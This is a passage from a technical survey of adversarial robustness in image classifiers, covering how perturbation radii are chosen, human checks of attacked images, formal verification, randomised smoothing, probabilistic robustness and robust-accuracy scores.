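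Some evidence from photographs already existed in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat, one ImageNet class, look like a shower curtain print, another ImageNet class. A random change of the same size has no such effect. Other work had found that changes of 32/255 could turn CIFAR-10 images of one class into images of another, although some researchers were already trying to make networks robust at that radius.

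### What the distance between classes shows

Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence that the usual radii are small enough. They found that the closest training images of different classes were more than two attack radii apart in four datasets. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label was 0.812 on MNIST, 0.220 on CIFAR-10, 0.110 on SVHN and 0.224 on Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 distance is about seven times the usual radius of 8/255, or 0.031.

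Yang and colleagues also proved that if any two possible members of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is accurate and robust at every radius below r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member, much as the classifier described earlier uses the nearest training image.

The theorem is about all the images that can occur, but Yang and colleagues measured only those in a dataset. They acknowledge that their results therefore don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new images. They expect close pairs to be rare because hardly any appear in the test sets, which is a reasonable argument about test scores.

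If the nearest dataset image with a different label is at distance d from x, then ε*(x) is at most d, so any radius larger than d is too large. ε*(x) can be much smaller than d, because an image outside the dataset with a different true class may be closer to x. A ball with a radius smaller than d can therefore still contain more than one true class.

Every MNIST test digit is at least 0.812 from every training digit with a different label, yet changes of at most 0.3 altered the true label of 21% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues tried. For these digits, the distance to the nearest sample with a different label overestimated ε*(x) by a factor of at least 2.7.

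Yang and colleagues also used smaller radii than many other researchers. Their radius for MNIST was 0.1, about a seventh of the smallest distance between classes. That distance is only about 2.5 times the more common radius of 0.3, and less than twice a radius of 0.4.

### Where the usual radii come from

Goodfellow and colleagues made the first argument for a particular radius, based on the precision of 8-bit images, which supports a radius below 1/255. But their attack on MNIST used a radius of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, which this argument did not justify.

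*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017), the paper that established adversarial training as the standard defence, used L∞ radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Later researchers used the same values to keep their results comparable. For ImageNet, the usual L∞ radius became 4/255.

In 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* made L∞ with a radius of 8/255 and L2 with a radius of 0.5 official settings for CIFAR-10. It started with these two metrics because researchers had studied them most. Following existing research makes sense for a ranking, which has to compare networks at the same radius because robust accuracy depends heavily on the radius, but it isn't evidence that 8/255 is the right limit for any application.

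The differences between datasets also suggest that the radii reflect what networks could achieve. The radius of 0.3 for MNIST is nearly ten times that for CIFAR-10 and about 19 times that for ImageNet. The need for protection doesn't differ this much between digits and photographs. One reason for the difference in radii is that black-and-white digits stay readable under larger changes. Another is probably that robust training had made little progress on photographs at larger radii.

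Scores at the fixed radii have risen slowly. In RobustBench's tables from late 2020, Madry and colleagues' network had 44.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best network had 65.9%. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the best score was 80.5%. A network with ordinary training scored 0% in both tables. By 2024, the best published result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.7%, and the best networks on ImageNet at 4/255 scored just under 60%.

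All these figures come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and are estimates rather than proven values. The evaluation also treats the original label as correct throughout the ball, even where the true label has changed.

### How visible a change of 8/255 is

Papers often call changes of up to 8/255 imperceptible. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, checked this for the images from their attacks on four models that answer questions about photographs. They measured how similar each original was to its altered version using LPIPS, which is lower for more similar images, and SSIM, which is higher. They compared these scores with those for two everyday changes, saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and cropping two pixels before resizing it.

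| Change | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack, L∞ radius 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's average LPIPS distance was about eleven times that of JPEG compression and slightly less than that of the crop. The crop's SSIM is low partly because SSIM is sensitive to small shifts. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the attack is comparable to a minor edit but visible on close inspection in a minority of images. LPIPS varied widely between images, reaching 0.385 for one.

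*RAID* (2025), a dataset of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an LPIPS of 0.09 and an SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.24 and 0.63 at 16/255, and 0.40 and 0.47 at 32/255. The paper avoids calling any of these changes imperceptible, because neither measure has a threshold for what people can see.

Both comparisons used formulas instead of human viewers. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the point at which viewers noticed a change depended on its pattern, so 8/255 can't be the limit of visibility for every change. A visible change also doesn't undermine a robustness claim as long as the true label stays the same.

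### People's accuracy on attacked photographs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether changes of up to 8/255 preserve the labels of CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a network and ran AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. The network classified 73.7% of the altered images correctly, the best result for this radius at the time. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong.

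The people chose the original label for about 64% of these images on average. Nobody labelled the other 7,371 images, but assuming people would have labelled them all correctly gives an upper estimate of 90.46% for their accuracy on the whole set. The attack targeted the network, so this figure doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed to mislead them.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one labeller chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. These images seemed to show a clear object of another class. The others showed nothing that people could recognise clearly.

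The result supports a 2020 prediction by Tramèr and colleagues. Attacks on ordinary networks usually add patterns that are meaningless to people. Attacks on highly robust networks have to change more meaningful features, so as networks improve, attacks within a radius that seemed safe for years can start to produce images whose correct label has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues separately estimated how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and its training data, and found that it levels off at about 90%, close to their estimate for people.

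They propose removing the 727 images from the benchmark, which raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human score from 90.5% to 96.5%. The correction is useful, but three labellers from one team are too few to settle which images are invalid, and GPT-4 is itself a neural network. The correction also covers only images on which this network failed. If the true label changes near one of the other 7,371 images while the network keeps its answer, the benchmark still counts that invariance error as a success.

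An L∞ radius of 8/255 is also too small for some purposes. On CIFAR-10, it excludes many harmless changes, such as the slight rotations of the dog and the horse in the study by Sharif and colleagues, although for a few images it already includes harmful ones.

### A separate radius for each input

Since ε*(x) varies between inputs, a single radius will be too large for some and unnecessarily small for others. Ideally, each input would have its own radius just below ε*(x), but finding ε*(x) requires the labelling oracle. Analysts can instead use substitutes based on the dataset or the network.

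One substitute is a radius slightly less than half the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. Balls around images with different labels then never overlap, so a classifier can be correct throughout all of them, and images far from other classes get larger balls. But the distance to that nearest image is only an upper limit for ε*(x), and even half of it can be too large. Half of 0.812 is 0.406, and people relabelled 88% of the hand-altered MNIST digits at a radius of 0.4.

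Another approach, described by Yang and colleagues as adversarial pruning, keeps the radius fixed and deletes training images until the remaining classes are far enough apart. This avoids contradictory requirements during training, but the deleted images tend to be borderline cases, where users may most need to know how the classifier behaves.

A third approach takes the radius from the network. MMA Training, a method from 2020, is designed to increase the distance between each training image and the network's decision boundary, so each image effectively has its own radius during training. At a fixed radius of 8/255, RobustBench lists its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 41.4%, slightly below the 44.0% for the method of Madry and colleagues. A test with one radius for all images can't show whether the individual radii were well chosen. The decision boundary also can't define how robust the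 network ought to be, because a network that is too sensitive at x would get a smaller radius there.

Knowing ε*(x) exactly would solve only part of the problem. In the example with the irrelevant background, ε*(x) is 0.1 and the harmless change to the background has a size of 0.4. A radius just below 0.1 prevents the test from requiring a wrong answer, but it excludes the background change. To include that change without requiring wrong answers, the analyst has to alter the shape of the neighbourhood.

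### Having an expert judge the counterexamples

An analyst can also keep a standard radius and check afterwards whether each reported failure is real. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), propose that a domain expert judge the counterexamples a verifier finds. The expert acts as a labelling oracle but may give an image several acceptable labels. The counterexample is a false positive if the classifier's answer at x′ is one of those labels, and otherwise a true positive, meaning a real mistake.

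Suppose a network reads a digit as 0 and a slightly altered copy as 6. If the expert thinks the copy could be either digit, the network has made no mistake, although it fails the usual test of local robustness.

Experts can't examine thousands of images, so Afzal and colleagues used groups of neural networks instead. They accepted a label if at least three of nine networks chose it for an MNIST image, or at least four of thirteen for a CIFAR-10 image. They then ran a leading verifier on 1,000 images from each dataset and manually checked the results for one network per dataset, both at a radius of 0.03.

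| Dataset | Counterexamples | False positives according to the group | False positives after manual checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The last column follows from the paper's counts of corrected cases, although the paper's text gives 12.86% for MNIST. A small radius doesn't prevent false positives, which occur even at 0.03, a tenth of the usual MNIST radius. Some unaltered digits are already ambiguous, and for these ε*(x) can be close to zero.

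The manual check also shows that the group of networks is an unreliable substitute for an expert. On MNIST, it missed 44 of the 79 false positives and wrongly classed 13 real mistakes as false positives. Its members have the same kinds of weakness as the network under test, and an altered image that misleads one network often misleads others.

Afzal and colleagues also had the group label the original image before verification, then restricted the verifier's search to predictions outside the accepted labels. If the group accepts 4 and 9 for a digit, a change from 9 to 4 no longer counts, but a change to 8 does. This is in effect targeted robustness with a separate list of forbidden classes for each image. For the MNIST network in the table, the share of false positives after manual checking fell to 3.2%. Across all three MNIST networks and two radii, the number of verified cases rose from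 1,572 to 1,682.

Expert review corrects for an overly large radius only when the classifier changes its answer. If the true label changes but the classifier keeps its answer, the verifier reports no counterexample and the expert has nothing to judge. The certified network that kept classifying altered digits as the originals would pass this review on every image for which it was certified. To find these mistakes, someone has to search for changes that alter the true label, as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

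## Every perturbation or most of them: proofs, attacks and sampling

Local robustness requires the same response for every input in the neighbourhood. A claim that a classifier is "robust to changes of up to ε on 95% of test images" may mean that a proof covers every such change, that an attack found no adversarial example, or that random changes rarely altered the answer. For similar networks, the figures from these three methods can differ by almost 100 percentage points.

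### Three formulas for three claims

Casadio and colleagues defined a separate measure for each claim. Let X be a set of inputs, B(x, ε) the ball of radius ε around x, and P(x′) the condition that the response to x′ must meet, such as keeping the predicted class. A(x) is the altered input that an attack A returns, and S(x, n) is a random sample of n points from the ball. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the statement after it is true and 0 otherwise.

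> constraint satisfaction = (1/|X|) Σₓ 𝟙(P(x′) for every x′ in B(x, ε))
>
> constraint security = (1/|X|) Σₓ 𝟙(P(A(x)))
>
> constraint accuracy = (1/|X|) Σₓ (1/n) Σ 𝟙(P(x′)), with the inner sum over all x′ in S(x, n)

Suppose a classifier answers "low" below 0.7 and "high" otherwise, and is tested at the single input 0.5 with a radius of 0.25. Constraint satisfaction is 0, because the interval contains inputs such as 0.72, where the answer is "high". Constraint security is 0 if the attack tests the upper end point, 0.75, but 1 if it tests only the lower one. Constraint accuracy is about 0.9, because a tenth of the interval lies above 0.7.

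Constraint satisfaction can't exceed either of the other measures, because an input that passes everywhere in the ball also passes every attack and every random test. Constraint security can be higher or lower than constraint accuracy, since an attack may find a counterexample that sampling misses, or the reverse. The names aren't standard. The paper that introduced the training method DL2 uses "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and colleagues call constraint security.

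### Why random changes miss adversarial examples

Suppose a flat decision boundary passes through an L2 ball of radius 1, at a distance of 0.1 from the centre. In two dimensions, 44% of the disc lies beyond the boundary, so a few random points would reveal the failure. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The part of the ball beyond the boundary then fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − 0.1²) = √0.99. Volume grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius, so the share of the volume beyond the boundary is at most

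> (√0.99)^3072 = 0.99^1536 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or two ten-millionths. The exact share is about one in 70 million. A million random samples would have a chance of only about 1.4% of finding a single adversarial example, although an attacker who knows the direction needs to move just a tenth of the radius.

Random changes also cancel out in an L∞ ball. For example, the weights in the first section's weighted sum of 784 pixels could all have the same absolute value. If each pixel moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the change in the score is then 48 times smaller than the change from moving every pixel by ε in the right direction.

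Casadio and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading sampling can be. Random sampling gave a constraint accuracy of 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness, but in the verification results given earlier, Marabou proved robustness for at most 1.5% of the images on the baseline networks. The comparison is not exact, because they verified smaller networks than they attacked, and Marabou may have failed to prove robustness for some images that were robust. Neither caveat is likely to explain such a large gap.

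Random changes also worked poorly in training. When Casadio and colleagues added randomly altered images to the training data, small networks resisted attacks less well than the baseline. An 18-layer network benefited, but less than it did from training on adversarial examples.

### What an attack can settle

A single adversarial example refutes a claim of local robustness, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A failed attack proves much less because, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it is usually impossible to tell whether a network trained to resist attacks is robust at an input or the attack missed the adversarial examples. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust, including Wong and Schmidt's network, which was broken by the improved Wasserstein attack.

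Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value. It is still useful because an attack takes far less time than a proof. Casadio and colleagues recommend using attacks to adjust the training settings, then running the verifier to confirm the result.

### Complete and incomplete verification

A verifier is sound if it returns "robust" only when the network is robust throughout the ball. It is also complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample instead of returning "unknown".

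Complete verification can be slow. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The difficulty comes from ReLU units whose input can have either sign within the ball, because the verifier may have to examine both cases for each one. With 30 such units, there can be 2^30 combinations, or more than a billion.

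Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, reduced verification time by verifying several images together when the network processes them similarly. If the joint proof fails, their verifier, BaVerLy, separates the image most likely to have caused the failure and continues with the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this cut the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5. The largest improvement was from 24 hours to 6.

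Incomplete verifiers save time by bounding the scores instead of examining every case. The small network from the first section, with one input and two hidden units, shows how this can fail. On the interval from −1 to 1, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ ranges from 0 to 3. The score of class 0 is h₂ + 1, which ranges from 1 to 4, and the score of class 1 is h₂ + 2, which ranges from 2 to 5. These ranges overlap, so a verifier that compares only the ranges can't rule out a change of class and returns "unknown". But the score of class 1 is always exactly 1 higher, because both scores contain the same h₂. A verifier that calculates the difference between the scores would prove this immediately.

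An incomplete method can therefore fail to prove robustness even when the network is robust. As Kwiatkowska and Zhang put it, no conclusion can be drawn from such a failure. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 60 of 100 images, finds counterexamples for 25 and gives no answer for 15. The share of robust images is then between 60% and 75%, and reporting only the 60% would hide this uncertainty. Comparing networks is also risky because the limits usually become looser as a network gets deeper, so a deeper network can have fewer proofs without being less robust.

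### The scale of verification in 2026

Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the values that a network's units compute. An annual competition shows what researchers attempt now. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 problems, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Many of these problems concern the robustness of image classifiers, but others concern controllers, power grids and databases.

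The networks for CIFAR-100 have up to 3.8 million parameters. The largest image classifier, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values, but its benchmark contains only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. A network can be included in the competition even if no tool can verify it.

Even in a verification competition, tools can answer "holds" based on different kinds of evidence. SobolBox gives this answer when sampling and optimisation find no violation, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The scoring rules discourage unjustified claims by awarding 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, deducting 150 for an incorrect answer, and giving zero for "unknown".

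Rounding complicates even formal proofs. Many verification algorithms treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round each result. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the rules have required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the limits. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on such borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

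### Lipschitz certificates

As explained earlier, a proven Lipschitz bound L and the margin m between the two highest scores together give a certificate for the predicted class. If L2 measures both the input and the output distances, the certified radius is

> m / (L√2).

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the highest score falls and the next highest rises by the same amount. Once L is known, this certificate requires only one run of the network, and it covers every input in the ball.

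*Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the correct class's score leads by 10.2, but this lead disappears within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.24 × √2 = 0.34. The formula also shows that any valid L for the ResNet-56 must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 103. A large lead is therefore no evidence of robustness unless L is known.

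The simplest way to find a valid L is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. If three layers can each stretch a change up to fivefold, L is 125, and a lead of 10.2 gives a certified radius of only 0.058. The real limit may be much smaller than 125, because the change that one layer stretches most may not be stretched as much by the next. A small certified radius, like the answer "unknown", therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example is nearby. To get larger radii, researchers build networks from layers that can't stretch a change at all and train them to produce large gaps between the scores.

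This method works less well for transformers, because their main component, the attention layer, has no finite Lipschitz bound over all possible inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* reported no known transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt, a 2026 method for other types of network, aims to extend these certificates to models with a billion parameters.

The software that calculates L can also be wrong. A common algorithm for finding the most a layer can stretch a change approaches the answer from below, so if it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in a widely used certifier that let it certify 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

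### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing creates a smoothed classifier g from an existing base classifier f by adding noise to the input. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to predict for x + z, where z is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

Suppose f predicts class A for these noisy copies with a probability of at least p_A, and every other class with a probability of at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g predicts A for every input within an L2 distance of

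> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the L2 radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On CIFAR-10, this converts to an L∞ radius of only 2.9/255.

With two classes, the proof looks for the base classifier that would make g easiest to change. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the base classifiers that give A a probability of p_A at x, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its probability for A is

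> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖2/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖2 < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at a distance of 0.64.

The proof requires no knowledge of the network's structure, so it works for networks far too large for a complete verifier. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 test images as correctly classified at an L2 radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3.0. The smoothed classifier for the larger radius used more noise, which allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. Its ordinary accuracy was 44%, compared with 67% for the classifier used at the smaller radius.

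### What a smoothing certificate covers

The guarantee applies to g, and f may still be fragile. Suppose f labels every number "low" except those between 0.501 and 0.502, which it labels "high". Its robustness radius at 0.5 is only 0.001. With σ = 0.1, however, f labels about 99.6% of the noisy copies of 0.5 "low", which gives g a certified radius of about 0.27. If a company certifies g but uses f to save time, the certificate does not apply to its product.

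The guarantee also depends on a statistical estimate, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit for its probability. If the network assigns 90,000 of these copies to class A, the lower limit is about 0.897, and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.63. They limited the chance of returning a false radius to at most 0.1%. If the estimate is correct, the guarantee covers every input in the ball, so the 0.1% is not a share of inputs that may be adversarial. Across 10,000 certified images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

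The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the certified radius is still only about 3.8σ. This is true even for a classifier that always gives the same answer, whose actual robustness radius is infinite.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction used only 100 noisy copies and took 0.15 seconds, but g gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius. It can't change the class that g would return with unlimited samples, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that g often gives no answer.

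The shape of the guaranteed neighbourhood depends on the noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p_A and p_B are all that is known about f, Gaussian noise guarantees the L2 ball of radius R and nothing outside it. Choosing Gaussian noise for convenience therefore also means choosing L2 as the distance. Earlier researchers had used Laplace noise to obtain a guarantee in L1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that certify regions of other shapes by using different amounts of noise in different directions.

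### Requiring robustness to most changes

Probabilistic robustness replaces "every" with "most". For a probability distribution D over the neighbourhood of x and a tolerated failure rate τ, it requires

> Pr(the response to x′ is equivalent to the response to x) ≥ 1 − τ, for x′ drawn from D.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, report this probability as a score between 0 and 1. They draw x′ from an L∞ ball and count a failure only if the network outputs a different class with confidence of at least δ. They reason that a wrong answer with low confidence is less dangerous because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low.

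*Robustness of Neural Networks* instead defines robustness over pairs of inputs, x and x′, that are both drawn from the distribution of real inputs and are close together. With high probability, the outputs for such a pair must differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. This definition describes the network's behaviour across typical inputs, so it gives no guarantee about any particular x.

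The distribution is also a choice, and the result can depend on it as much as on the classifier. The table uses the earlier classifier that switches from "low" to "high" at 0.7, with an input of 0.5 and a radius of 0.25.

| Distribution of x′ | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.25 to 0.75 | 10% |
| Normal around 0.5, standard deviation 0.1, cut off at 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.7% |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 0.75, as from a sensor that reads too high | 20% |

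If the tolerated failure rate is 5%, the classifier passes only with the normal distribution. Levy and Katz allow any distribution but use a uniform one by default. *Robustness of Neural Networks* suggests using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, which it expects to be the usual case. The result may still be informative, but it applies only to the standard distribution. Levy and Katz give scratches on a camera lens as an example of a random fault. But a scratch changes a connected group of pixels in a similar way, whereas their default noise changes each pixel independently.

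The case for probabilistic robustness is strongest when nobody is trying to cause a failure. Engineers certify aircraft with parts that sometimes break, such as jet engines, by estimating how often they fail and showing that the aircraft as a whole is safe enough. Levy and Katz want a similar estimate for neural networks. A proof that no adversarial example exists may be impossible for a useful network, and it would also have to cover changes that are very unlikely to occur in service.

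Levy and Katz, however, cite aviation guidance that an extremely improbable failure should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate per input is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion independent samples, even if none of them fails.

Levy and Katz avoid such large samples by fitting a normal distribution to the network's highest confidence in any wrong class. For one CIFAR-10 image, they made 10,000 random changes of up to 0.04 per pixel value. This confidence averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059, and the fitted curve gave a score of about 96% for a threshold of δ = 0.6. Fewer than 13% of the test images produced normally distributed values, so for the others the method transforms the values and checks the fit again. If the fit is still poor, it gives no score.

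This is reasonable for estimating failure rates of a few per cent, but much less convincing for very rare failures, because a few hundred or a few thousand samples give almost no information about the extreme end of the curve. A sample can pass a statistical test for normality even if the rare inputs that cause failures follow a different pattern.

A low failure rate offers little protection against an attacker, who in effect chooses the distribution and can put all of its probability on the inputs that fail. In the example with 3,072 dimensions, the classifier keeps its answer for all but about one in 70 million random changes, a probabilistic robustness of 99.999998%. An attacker who can estimate the direction of the boundary will still succeed by moving the image a tenth of the radius.

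## From robustness at one input to a score for the whole model

Proofs, attacks and sampling each test the neighbourhood of one input, but someone choosing between networks usually wants a single score for each. The most common score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly throughout a neighbourhood of fixed radius. It does not measure how far each input is from the nearest misclassified point, and it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the test set.

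### Robust accuracy and astuteness

Let ρ(x) be the robustness radius at x, h(x) the predicted class and y the correct label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define two probabilities for an input drawn at random from the data distribution:

> robustness = Pr(ρ(x) ≥ ε)
>
> astuteness = Pr(ρ(x) ≥ ε and h(x) = y)

For a classifier that always gives the same answer, robustness is 100% at every ε, but astuteness is only as high as ordinary accuracy.

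Robust accuracy is astuteness measured on a test set. Some researchers count only the inputs that the network classifies correctly when unaltered. If a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and is robust at 60 of those, its robust accuracy is 60% by the usual definition and 75% when the misclassified images are left out. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 100% by the second definition. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) lists astuteness, adversarial accuracy and certified accuracy as other terms for robust accuracy.

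High accuracy doesn't guarantee high astuteness, even with unlimited training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose there are two classes, and every input has its usual label with probability 0.9 and the other label with probability 0.1. As the training set grows, the classifier's accuracy approaches 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. But the nearest example with the unusual label also gets closer to every input. Wang and colleagues proved that the robustness radius then shrinks to zero, so astuteness approaches zero at every positive radius.

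### What a test score says about a new input

A robust accuracy of 100% on a test set does not guarantee robustness at other inputs. For example, the threshold classifier that switches at 0.7 has a robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 0.1 on the test inputs 0.1 and 0.5, both correctly labelled "low", but its robustness radius at 0.69 is only 0.01.

A test score can support a statistical claim if the test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as future inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, then implies that robust accuracy on n inputs differs from astuteness by less than t with a probability of at least

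> 1 − 2·exp(−2nt²).

At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 100 images and 1.4 points for 10,000. These margins don't apply to images from a different source, such as a new camera. If the network is astute at 95% of future inputs, it will fail the test at about one in twenty, and the score doesn't identify which ones.

### How the radius can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models classify the same five test inputs correctly but have different robustness radii.

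| Model | Robustness radii | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.02, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 100% | 0% |

B leads by 40 percentage points at ε = 0.03 and trails by 60 at ε = 0.05. A has the larger average radius (0.062, compared with 0.04), but its smallest radius is half of B's. B is the better choice if changes to the input never exceed 0.03, but it has no protected inputs if they can reach 0.05.

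The ranking of real networks can also reverse when the radius changes. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, compared two MNIST networks named "net" and "relu 4 1024" on training images that each had classified correctly. At an L∞ radius of 0.012, which is common in verification research, "net" scored 100% and "relu 4 1024" scored 93%. At a radius of 0.04, the scores were 49% and 66%.

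Bosman and colleagues make three objections to using robust accuracy at a single radius:

- Someone has to choose the radius in advance, and may not have the knowledge to do so.
- The score doesn't show how large a change each input can tolerate.
- Similar scores can hide large differences between networks. For example, a network with a radius of 0.031 at every input and one with a radius of 0.3 at every input both score 100% at ε = 0.03.

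These objections matter less when the application limits how much an input can change, as when a camera rounds pixel values. Robust accuracy at that radius is then the relevant score, and tolerating larger changes has no benefit. When the size of the change is uncertain, as it usually is, a single score can favour the wrong network.

### Robustness distributions

Bosman and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distribution of robustness radii over many inputs. A plot of the share of radii that are at least ε shows the robust accuracy at every ε, excluding inputs that the network misclassifies even without perturbation.

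A verifier usually checks one value of ε at a time, so finding a robustness radius requires a search. A proof of robustness at one ε also covers every smaller value, and an adversarial example at one ε also rules out robustness at every larger value, so a binary search can discard about half of the remaining values after each answer. Bosman and colleagues searched 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. They recorded the largest value at which the verifier proved robustness, even if it ran out of time or memory at larger values, so every recorded radius is a lower bound on the true radius. For example, they recorded 0.003 if the verifier found a proof at 0.003 and an adversarial example at 0.005.

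Some checks take much longer than others, so two were run at once, at different values. A proof of robustness at the larger value makes the check at the smaller one unnecessary, and an adversarial example at the smaller value makes the check at the larger one unnecessary. Running the checks in pairs cut the average waiting time per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9, but used about a quarter more processor time.

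The main experiment covered 12 fully connected MNIST networks without robust training, whose test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, Bosman and colleagues used the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training and first 100 test images. This gave 2,301 combinations of network and image. A failed check left extra uncertainty about the radius in only 61 of these (2.6%).

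For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most radii are fairly small and a few are much larger. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Bosman and colleagues conclude that a sample of images can describe a network's robustness on new images from the same source. This is plausible, but with about 100 images per network, a statistical test can easily miss moderate differences.

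The radii also depend on the particular pairing of image and network, so an image that is easy to attack on one network may be hard to attack on another. The average rank correlation between two networks' radii was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, where 1 means that both networks rank the images in the same order. The correlations were lowest, at 0.18 and 0.13, between "net" and "relu 4 1024", the pair whose ranking reversed.

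The method works less well on robustly trained networks and on harder datasets. For one MNIST network, failed checks left extra uncertainty for 5% of the test images after ordinary training, but for 31% to 35% after adversarial training. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier returned no result at any ε for 30% of the test images, and for up to 62% after adversarial training. Bosman and colleagues excluded this network from further analysis. The log-normal pattern also did not hold on test images for any of the four adversarially trained versions of the two fully connected MNIST networks they examined.

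Distributions are also harder to compare than single numbers. Kielhöfer and colleagues propose the robustness margin, the largest radius at which the network is robust for all but a share σ of correctly classified inputs. In an experiment with three MNIST networks, about 100 radii per network were enough to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, if they assumed that the radii followed a log-normal distribution. Without that assumption, they needed at least 200.

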